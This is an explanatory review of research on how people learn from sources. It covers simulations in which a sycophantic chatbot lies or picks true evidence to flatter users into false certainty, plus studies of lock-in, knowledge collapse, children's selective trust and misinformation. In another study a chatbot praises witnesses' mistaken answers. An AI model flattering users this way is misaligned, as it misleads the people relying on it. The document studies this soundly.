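The model has one user, one bot and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. In the simulations it is safe, but the user starts at a credence of 0.5. Only the bot can look up evidence. Each piece of evidence is favourable with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous, and the user knows these figures. A round of conversation has four steps:

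1. The user says whether she thinks the vaccine is safe, choosing at random in proportion to her credence. At 0.7 she says "safe" 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence that she can't see.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks it at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most raise her confidence in what she has just said, true or not.
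4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Her new credence affects what she says in the next round, which in turn affects the bot's next report. The sycophancy parameter, π, is the probability that the bot replies sycophantically in a given round. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, and counted those in which the user at some point became more than 99% confident that the vaccine was dangerous.

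One report is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she needs 12 more unfavourable reports than favourable ones to reach that point. With an impartial bot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. According to PPC Land, half of conversations reach false certainty when π is 1. The reports then have no connection with the vaccine, and the opinions she happens to voice early on determine her conclusion. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up evidence at random. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every positive value of π, so the feedback does harm beyond that of the falsehoods themselves.

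They next required the bot to tell the truth but let it choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. This lowered the rate of false certainty considerably, but the rate stayed above the baseline even at π = 0.1. The model's figures show how true reports can mislead. If the bot always chooses evidence to please, it can find an unfavourable piece 64% of the time when the user says "dangerous". When she says "safe", it reports an unfavourable piece only if both are unfavourable, which happens 16% of the time. At a credence of 0.5, these average 40%, the same rate as an impartial bot's, so most users drift towards the truth. But if she gets three more unfavourable reports than favourable ones early on, her credence in the false claim rises to 0.77, and the next report has a 53% chance of being unfavourable. That chance rises towards 64% as she grows more certain.

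### A user who knows about sycophancy

In the last test, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimate as the bot replies. If the bot seems very sycophantic, she largely ignores it and her belief stays near 0.5. PPC Land notes that the chart of false certainty runs only to 0.015 for these users, compared with 0.6 for unsuspecting users. The rate of false certainty was still significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined at higher values because constant agreement is easy to detect. A sycophantic bot that had to tell the truth misled warned users more often than a lying bot did, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

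The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore two different listeners. The unsuspecting user applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a false assumption about her source, like the man who goes to 0.69, and all the dramatic figures are for her. The warned user understands how her source works. When she is 99% confident, she should still expect to be wrong about once in 100 times. If she starts at even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in the falsehood can't exceed 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. Sycophancy can still raise her risk at some of these values, and it did so slightly. Chandra and colleagues concluded that awareness campaigns would reduce spiraling without eliminating it. Their numbers suggest that warnings could be more effective than this conclusion implies if people can use them as well as the warned user does, but that is a demanding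 assumption.

The high rates also depend on the user hearing from nobody else. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier models for this assumption, and places users in a social network to test whether a few well-connected people who know about the problem can stop false beliefs from spreading. By a simple estimate for the vaccine example, two independent pieces of evidence in every round would, on average, move even a convinced user back toward the truth if the sycophantic bot said only true things. She would need more than five if the bot was free to lie and always did so to please her.

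Other assumptions affect the size of the result more than its direction. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers to be plausible, without estimating them from data. Users who started with more confidence in the truth spiraled less often, but the differences between conditions stayed the same. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which uses a different mathematical approach, finds that sycophantic feedback amplifies a user's initial leaning only beyond a critical threshold.

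### Honest evidence from a partial source

Economists had already studied how someone could mislead a perfect reasoner without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but by law he must report the full outcome honestly.

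If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant has only a 30% chance of being guilty. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge believes there is exactly a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. She is indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

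The investigation doesn't increase the number of cases the judge decides correctly. She gets 70 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

Bayes' rule prevents the prosecutor from changing the judge's average credence in guilt. Her credence is 0.5 in 60 of 100 cases and 0 in the other 40, which averages 0.3, the same as before. But he can arrange for more cases to reach the point where she convicts. He gains nothing if she would have convicted anyway, or if his reward rises in proportion to her credence instead of depending on a cut-off. She could also defeat him by ordering her own tests.

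An online pharmacy that decides which drug trials its chatbot may search is much like the prosecutor, and customers who know this may still buy the pills. The truthful sycophant differs from the prosecutor because it sees the evidence before choosing what to report, which the prosecutor's rules forbid, and because it reinforces whatever each user says instead of pushing everyone towards one verdict. Selecting evidence isn't always harmful, since good teachers choose examples that help pupils reach the right idea sooner.

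### When people and chatbots learn from each other

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended Chandra and colleagues' model by having the user then talk to a friend, who assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. After ten rounds with a user who had consulted a fully sycophantic bot, the friend's beliefs had shifted by about 10% compared with a case where the bot had been impartial. Users who knew about sycophancy almost never became deluded themselves, yet they passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as unsuspecting users did.

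This finding is less serious than it sounds, because Konigsberg compares the friend with one whose informant had learned from an impartial bot and so had probably found out the truth. By that standard, a wary user who ignores the bot and stays at 0.5 counts as a source of distortion, even though she has only failed to help.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a much larger loop, in which a chatbot learns from people who have learned from it. Each user estimates a quantity by repeatedly taking honest but imprecise measurements of it. The chatbot pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence and reports an even more confident answer.

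Whether this leads to lasting error depends on how much the chatbot trusts each user (λ₁) and how much each user trusts the chatbot (λ₂). If there are *N* − 1 users, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. When it is above 1, the weight of the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Random errors in the early measurements then determine what everyone believes, and they all become certain of something false, a result called lock-in.

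The condition looks easy to meet. With 100 users, it holds if both weights are above 0.1. With a million users, the weights only need to be above 0.001, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The condition is harder to meet if the chatbot only averages its users' beliefs. With 100 users, it would give each a weight of 0.01, so λ₂ would have to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

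Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people consulting an authority that knew only what those people believed. The simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. But they received no fresh evidence, and in the mathematical model fresh evidence prevents lock-in when trust is low enough. Qiu and colleagues say fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion might also prevent it. Their evidence from real chat records was mixed.

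Two other models suggest ways to make such a loop safer. In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, people average their neighbours' opinions while an AI system trained on the population feeds a summary back to them. Some choices of training weights reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of settings, but only if the system updates slowly enough. Separate systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every setting. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. Easy copying gave the population no lasting advantage (a result known as Rogers' paradox) unless people went back to learning for themselves when a copied answer failed.

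### Accurate advice and the loss of shared knowledge

In the models described so far, people end up with false beliefs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loss that could happen even if the AI system's advice is accurate and nobody misunderstands it.

The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both, and people often acquire them together. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and may also learn something that would help thousands of others if she wrote it up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Her main reason for doing the work is to fix her own system. If an AI system supplies the fix, she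 sensibly saves herself the effort, but she also never writes the public explanation.

General knowledge also goes out of date, so each generation has to add to it. As the stock of general knowledge shrinks, learning about one's own situation becomes less useful because people have less to combine it with. They then put less effort into learning, and the stock shrinks further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls, which economists measure as an elasticity. An elasticity of 4 means that effort falls to a sixteenth when the return halves. In the model, collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. This is because when a small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to a quarter. At 6, it falls to an eighth, which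 is too little to maintain the stock, so the stock keeps shrinking.

If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI system is. When its accuracy is below a certain threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts with too little loses it. When its accuracy is above that threshold, every society ends with no general knowledge. If the elasticity is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge settles at a positive level. Better AI advice still lowers that level, and beyond some point further improvement makes people worse off in the long run. Pooling human knowledge more effectively raises the accuracy threshold, but only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the group that shares the knowledge.

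The collapse looks especially severe because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so even perfect personal advice eventually helps no one. This may be too strong, since a patient could benefit from an AI system recommending the right pill even without general knowledge. Their basic model also assumes that the AI system adds no general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects to this, and notes that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the first objection in an extension where AI-generated data adds to general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge can then still fall a long way, but not to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues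 that overlap would change its stability results.

### What a model can establish

A formal model can show that a bad outcome is possible under stated assumptions, sometimes even when nobody is foolish or dishonest, but not how often it occurs. That depends on quantities such as π, the two trust weights and the elasticity of effort in real populations. Konigsberg says that his simulation does not measure how far distortion spreads among people. Even a good estimate of π would not give the rate of false certainty, which also depends on how long people talk, how often they state an opinion and what else they read.

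Researchers can use records of real conversations to test whether a proposed mechanism is at work. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. They found that influence in both directions between human and chatbot explained the logs much better than influence mainly from the human. Because everyone in the sample had already shown such thinking, the logs can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot users ever do.

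## Experiments on how people learn facts and concepts from teachers

The listeners in these models reason correctly from whatever they assume about a speaker. Psychologists have studied what real learners assume, often by testing young children, who depend on other people for much of what they know.

### How children choose whom to believe

Experiments on selective trust test whether children believe some speakers more readily than others. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed three- and four-year-olds films in which a man asked two women to name a familiar object, such as a spoon. One called it a spoon and the other called it a duck. After four familiar objects, he brought out four that the children couldn't name, such as a part from a toilet. One woman called it a "fep" and the other a "riff". The children chose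 which woman to ask before they heard the answers, and afterwards said which word they thought was right.

The table gives the share of new words that children accepted from the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

| Accuracy of the two women on familiar objects | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
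| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman only if she had made no mistakes. If both women had made at least one, the children chose more or less at random, and some complained that neither woman was very good at answering. Four-year-olds seemed to keep a rough count of errors. But in the hardest comparison, they chose to ask the 75% accurate woman only 53% of the time.

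*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which four-year-olds showed this preference but three-year-olds did not. Pasquini and colleagues made the speakers easier to tell apart, for example by keeping them in the same seats and referring to them by shirt colour, which may be why their three-year-olds did better. In the earlier study, which tested 119 children, both age groups trusted a speaker who knew the names of things over one who admitted she didn't. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that the preference for an accurate speaker could last up to a week.

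*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) combined 88 experiments on three- to six-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable speakers. Researchers disagree about when this preference begins. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers on word learning and concluded that even the youngest children studied were selective. But Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, found no selectivity in two-year-olds, even when they tracked the children's eye movements instead of asking them to choose. The five-year-olds in the same research were selective, apparently because they judged one speaker to be reliable, since differences in attention did not explain their choices.

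Preschoolers therefore already use a speaker's track record, which Goldman thought might be the most useful evidence for a novice. But the experiments make this unusually easy, because the children know the right names for the familiar objects and hear two speakers contradict each other about the new ones. Schmid and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which preschoolers met a reliable and an unreliable speaker, but only one of them then taught the new word. The children accepted the word from either speaker. A person who asks only one chatbot similarly hears no second speaker to compare it with.

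Children also respond to cues that are less closely tied to accuracy. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that four- and five-year-olds preferred confident speakers to hesitant ones. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children were more likely to choose the hesitant one. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character said things that had to be true but told the children nothing, while another gave information the children couldn't check. By age five, children consistently preferred to learn from the informative character. This preference is often sensible, but it would also favour a speaker who makes up details.

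It is less clear how well children resist a likeable speaker who is often wrong. The 2020 meta-analyses found that four- to six-year-olds consistently gave more weight to a speaker's knowledge than to social qualities, but three-year-olds did not. However, Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, reviewed effect sizes from earlier studies and found that the preference for accurate speakers almost disappeared when social cues interfered. The median effect of accuracy on which word children accepted was 0.96 standard deviations for four-year-olds in general, but −0.17 when social cues were also present.

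### Eye contact and general knowledge

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants are prepared to learn from teachers long before they can compare track records. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, infants recognize certain signals that an adult is trying to teach them something. *Meaning as mentalization* lists eye contact, responses that take turns with the infant's own, and the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The theory predicts that after such a signal, the infant will treat what the adult shows them as general knowledge. If a father catches his daughter's eye and then shows her how to open a jar, she should learn something about jars in general, not just that one.

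The early evidence came from infants' tendency to follow an adult's gaze. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes an experiment in which six-month-olds looked where an adult looked if the adult had first made eye contact or used infant-directed speech, but not if an animation had drawn the infants' attention to the adult's face. Other researchers later found the same pattern among infants in Vanuatu.

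Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, got a different result with a more striking signal. An adult looked down and shivered without making eye contact, then looked at an object. Six-month-olds followed her gaze, as they did after eye contact, but not when she only looked down first. Eye contact may therefore work because it gets the infant's attention. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few studies that compared the two explanations directly, and their results were inconsistent.

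Even a clear result about gaze would not test the theory's larger claim, because an infant can follow an adult's eyes to a jar without learning anything about jars in general. Infant findings more broadly also call for caution. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication attempt by a group of laboratories, found evidence against another well-known result, that infants prefer helpful characters.

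### The toy with four functions

Another view is that eye contact matters less, and that children learn from a demonstration by working out why the teacher chose it. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, using a toy made of coloured pipes at a science museum. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. The toy also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a pair of tubes with mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

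The experimenter introduced the toy to 85 children aged four to six in one of four ways:

- With 25 children, she said she would show them how the toy worked, made it squeak, and did it again.
- With 20, she gave the same lesson but broke off straight afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down.
- With 20, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and then repeated the action.
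- With 20, she only showed them the toy and looked at it.

She then told all the children to see whether they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

| | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time playing | 119 seconds | 180 seconds | 133 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of time on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not compared |
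| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

After the full lesson, children tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also stopped sooner, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because they tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute. Children whose lesson was interrupted got the same eye contact, words and squeak, yet they explored much like children who had seen no demonstration.

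A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the teacher had to address the child directly. Children found an average of 0.50 of the toy's other functions after being taught themselves, and 0.75 after watching her teach another child. They found 1.31 after watching her teach their parent the same lesson, and 1.00 after hearing her say that she liked to make the toy squeak. Bonawitz and colleagues think that children apply a lesson to themselves if the learner knows about as much as they do. Perhaps the children paid less attention to their parents than to an unfamiliar child, although they learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

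The groups were small, and the average loss was only about half a function. Later work suggests that the effect depends on how the teacher gives the lesson. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with another toy that had four functions. Instruction made them spend longer on the function the teacher cared about, but they tried fewer other things only if she had also demonstrated that function beforehand. The teacher's wording can matter too. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* cites evidence that children copy pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing that one particular woman always does it that way.

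### Why a missing demonstration can be evidence

Bonawitz and colleagues predicted their results from a model developed by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths. The learner in the model applies Bayes' rule, but assumes that a knowledgeable teacher chose the demonstration to help her reach the truth. If *h* is a possibility about the toy and *d* is a demonstration, a simple form of the model has two parts, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

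learner's credence in *h* after seeing *d* ∝ credence in *h* before × chance that the teacher shows *d* if *h* is true

chance that the teacher shows *d* if *h* is true ∝ learner's credence in *h* after seeing *d*

Each part depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a learner who makes no assumptions about the teacher and then alternates between the two parts.

Suppose a girl thinks a toy has a 50% chance of being able to squeak and an independent 50% chance of being able to light up. If she sees someone make it squeak by accident, her credence in the light stays at 0.5. If a teacher makes it squeak on purpose, the girl can also consider what else the teacher could have shown. With a toy that does both, the teacher could show the squeak, the light or both. Showing only one would leave the girl with a credence of 0.5 that the toy does both, while showing both would make her certain.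 A teacher who chooses each option with probability proportional to that credence shows both functions half the time and only the squeak a quarter of the time. If the toy has no light, she always shows only the squeak. Seeing only the squeak is therefore four times as likely if there is no light, so the girl's credence in the light falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the teacher expects the girl to reason this way and the girl takes that into account, her credence falls further, to 0.125.

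If the teacher is interrupted, children can't infer that the toy has no other functions, because the teacher might have been about to show the light. They can't infer it from an accidental demonstration either, because someone who has just found the toy doesn't know what else it can do. The model also explains why teaching is efficient. If the teacher had known about all four functions and shown them all, children who stopped looking would have missed very little.

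The children in the experiment reasoned well, but the experimenter was hiding something. They made much the same mistake as the users in Batista and Griffiths' model, who treated a chatbot's examples as a fair sample. An adult who thinks a chatbot is knowledgeable and thorough could make it too. If the chatbot's list of warnings about Paxlovid leaves out verapamil, the adult might conclude that verapamil is safe to take with Paxlovid.

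### When the learner needs a new concept

A child can also believe a teacher and remember the words, but understand them differently from how the teacher meant them. In *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) studied how children interpret the statement that the earth is round. Young children usually start out thinking the earth is flat. They also assume that unsupported things fall down, which *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994) calls a presupposition. Under these assumptions, people on the underside of a ball would fall off.

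Some children solve the problem by imagining a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, and others imagine a ball with a flattened top. Vosniadou and Brewer call these synthetic models, because they combine what adults have said with what the child already believed. A child with such a model will say that the earth is round, and her teacher may not notice the mistake until he asks whether a person could fall off the edge. She comes to see the earth as a sphere only once she reinterprets the assumptions behind her first model, for instance by learning that "down" means towards the centre of the earth.

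Psychologists and educators have given different explanations for why telling people something often isn't enough to change their beliefs. In 1982, George Posner and colleagues compared learners to scientists who change theories. A learner gives up an idea when she is dissatisfied with it and has a replacement that she understands, finds plausible and can use to explain new things. The girl who pictured a hollow earth may be satisfied with her model, since it fits both what her teacher told her and the flat ground she sees. Posner's account suggests that her teacher should start by giving her a problem she can't solve with her model, such as how a ship can sail around the world.

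*Cognitive science and science education* (Carey, 1986) described a difficulty that comes before dissatisfaction. People understand a text by relating it to schemata, the structures of knowledge they already have. A puzzling passage can become clear when a reader learns that it describes a serenade, because she already knows what a serenade is. But science lessons are supposed to give pupils schemata they don't have yet. Carey called this a real paradox and blamed many problems in science teaching on not taking it seriously. In the earth example, an explanation that uses "down" in the new sense will not help a girl who knows only the old sense.

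Michelene Chi argued that misconceptions can persist because learners put a concept in the wrong category. Many pupils, for example, think of electric current as a substance that a battery supplies and a bulb uses up. They can learn more facts about current from a teacher and still think of it as a substance. Chi thought pupils had to learn about the right category, in this case a kind of process, before they could move the concept into it.

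These accounts suggest different lessons, but a single pupil could have all three problems. They also all assume that the learner's mistaken ideas are coherent, which some researchers reject. Kampeza and Ravanis (2012), in *Children's understanding of the earth's shape*, contrast the mental-model view with a fragmentation view, on which young children have separate bits of knowledge about the earth but no coherent picture of it. On the fragmentation view, a child who says that people live inside the ball may be improvising an answer to a strange question. If so, she has less to unlearn, and telling her more might be enough. Kampeza and Ravanis also point out that children's ideas become more scientific with age and teaching, and that most of this has to come from adults because children can't see the earth's shape from the ground.

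### Feeling that one understands

Adults often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

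People's first ratings of their own understanding averaged around the middle of the scale, Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell after people tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

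Part of the fall in ratings may come from people interpreting the question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Similarly, people may first rate how well they can use a zip and then, after writing the explanation, rate how well they know its parts. If so, they were less deluded than they appeared, although they still had not noticed that they lacked this deeper knowledge.

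People can also feel that they understand something because others understand it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, including a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, without explaining them. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not. Ratings were low in both cases, and Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, described the effect as small but consistent. The first experiment had only 69 participants, but three more followed. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found the predicted effect in China, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

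The effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb think that people fail to separate their own knowledge from knowledge that others hold and could share. This may be partly reasonable, because a person who can easily look something up is closer to understanding it than a person who can't. But the participants had been told nothing about how the rock glowed. A chatbot makes explanations of almost everything available on a phone, so it might give users the same sense of understanding before they have read any of them.

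### How far these findings apply to adults

The studies of understanding tested adults, so they are directly relevant to adult users. But they measured how well people thought they understood something, and a person's confidence in a claim can change even if their sense of understanding doesn't.

The findings about children need more care because whom a child trusts can change greatly within a few years. Margoni (2026) showed 445 children and 32 adults a respected leader and a bully who used the same new word for different objects. Toddlers tended to believe the bully, whereas older children and adults believed the leader. Someone who had tested only toddlers would therefore have made the wrong prediction about adults.

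Most selective-trust experiments also use made-up words such as "fep", so a child loses nothing by being wrong. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a field study, tested a decision with more at stake. An unfamiliar adult made claims that preschoolers knew to be true or false, then tried to lead them to another part of the school grounds. When the stranger was a woman, children were less willing to go with her if her claims had been false. Adults have other defences against bad advice, such as knowing why a company might recommend its own product, and experiments on adult advice-taking test how well they use these defences.

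Adults might not explore the toy as the children did. They know that teachers run out of time and that manuals leave things out, so they might infer less from what a teacher doesn't show. Or they might be quicker to decide that a confident expert has covered everything. The model allows for both, because its prediction depends on how complete the learner expects the lesson to be.

Classroom research has a different limitation. Pupils spend years on subjects such as the shape of the earth, with teachers who test them and go back over their mistakes. An adult who asks an AI system how two drugs interact may spend five minutes on the question, and nobody will check afterwards how they understood the answer.

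## Experiments on suggestion, advice and correction among people

Adults know far more than preschoolers, and they can compare what someone tells them with what they remember or have worked out. Psychologists have tested how well this protects them. In different experiments, they gave people false details about an event they had witnessed, gave them advice on a question they had already answered, or told them that something they had read was untrue.

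### How a question can change a memory

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The question used a different verb for each of five groups of nine students.

| "About how fast were the cars going when they ... each other?" | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| smashed into | 40.8 mph |
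| collided with | 39.3 mph |
| bumped | 38.1 mph |
| hit | 34.0 mph |
| contacted | 31.8 mph |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, but the actual speed had little effect on the students' estimates. They averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph might pick 40 because "smashed" suggests a higher speed, without remembering the crash any differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students and one film. They asked 50 students the "smashed" question and 50 the "hit" question, and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third group. Among students who gave similar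 speed estimates, those who heard "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely, on average, to report glass.

Loftus and Palmer proposed that the students had merged what they saw with what the question implied. This is suggestion in the strict sense, because the question presupposed that the crash was violent but didn't state it. Even so, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said there was no glass.

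In later experiments, people usually watch an event, such as a car passing a stop sign, and then read an account or answer questions that mention a false detail, such as a yield sign. The experimenter then tests their memory of the event and compares it with the memory of people who were not given the false detail. The loss of accuracy is called the misinformation effect.

*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews half a century of this work and describes when the effect is larger. People accept a false detail more readily if it comes long after the event, when they remember less to compare it with. Witnesses to a filmed burglary were more likely to adopt a false detail after encountering it three times than after encountering it once, and more likely still if it came in different forms. Young children and older adults are more susceptible on average, and people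 who score well on intelligence tests are less so. But people with extraordinarily detailed memories of their own lives accepted misinformation as often as everyone else. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), witnesses accepted more false details when questioned by a chatbot that praised their mistaken answers than when they answered a written questionnaire.

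A 2014 meta-analysis found that warning people after they had encountered misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, but the warning did nothing in some studies and removed the effect completely in others. Warnings about a specific detail work much better than general ones, and warnings given in advance can wear off after a long delay. The standing notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is both general and given in advance, so these results give little reason to expect it to help much.

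### Does the original memory survive?

Marcia Johnson's work on source monitoring suggests how a witness can come to report seeing something she only read about. People work out where a memory came from using clues such as how vivid it is and what else they remember with it, and they sometimes get it wrong. A witness may remember a screwdriver from the written account and conclude that she saw it. In the same way, the man with the pills might remember a month later the chatbot's claim that Paxlovid is safe with verapamil, and believe that he read it in the leaflet. Learning that chatbots invent things would then not weaken his belief, because he no longer connects it with a chatbot.

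In the 1970s and early 1980s, most researchers thought that the false detail also damaged the memory of the true one. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the usual test couldn't show this. Suppose a film shows a hammer, a later account mentions a screwdriver, and the test asks people to choose between them. Of 100 people who never read about the screwdriver, perhaps 40 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, half of them correctly, so 70 answer correctly. Of 100 people who did read about it, 40 again remember the hammer, but another 40 remember the screwdriver and choose it. The last 20 guess, so only 50 answer correctly. Accuracy is 20 percentage points lower, although reading about the screwdriver made nobody forget the hammer.

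Some people may also remember both tools but choose the screwdriver because they trust the account more than their own memory, or because they think the experimenter wants that answer. Trusting the account would be deference, which would produce the same answer on this test as memory loss.

McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the final choice to one between the hammer and a new item, such as a wrench. A remembered screwdriver can't affect this choice, so in the example both groups would score 70. In their experiments, misled people did as well as the others.

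Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the new test might not be sensitive enough to detect a real loss. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, changed the test again, so that people answered yes or no to each item instead of choosing between two. One reason to doubt the hammer-or-wrench test is that it may help people remember. Someone who would have answered "screwdriver" has to keep searching their memory when it isn't an option, and may then remember the hammer. Loftus and others found in 1989 that misled people did take longer to choose the original item on this test.

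In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) tried to remove people's reasons for deferring to a false account. They showed 72 students a series of slides, gave them a partly false account of the slides, then told them that some of it was false and asked them to write down every detail they remembered from either source. The students recalled 47.2% of the original details when the account had been neutral about them and 36.8% when it had contradicted them.

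Guessing could explain part of this gap. When Belli and colleagues ran 36 more students through the same procedure without showing them the details, they found that lucky guesses alone would have produced a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap remained when they looked only at the details that this problem did not affect, and three further experiments controlled better for guessing. They concluded that misinformation can impair memory even within minutes, and that people also mistake the source of the misinformation. In the first experiment, students who recalled a suggested detail claimed to have both seen and read it about 9% of the time.

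The objection was therefore correct about the early experiments, which could not distinguish between people whose memory had been damaged and people who simply trusted the account they were given. Later experiments have found evidence of damage, but on the hammer-or-wrench test it appears mainly when the original detail was conspicuous and several days passed before the test.

### Lost in the mall

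In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant the memory of an entire event. They gave 24 people accounts of four childhood events, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true, and the fourth was a false story in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall, cried, and was reunited with the family with an elderly person's help. Six of the 24 reported remembering all or part of the false event.

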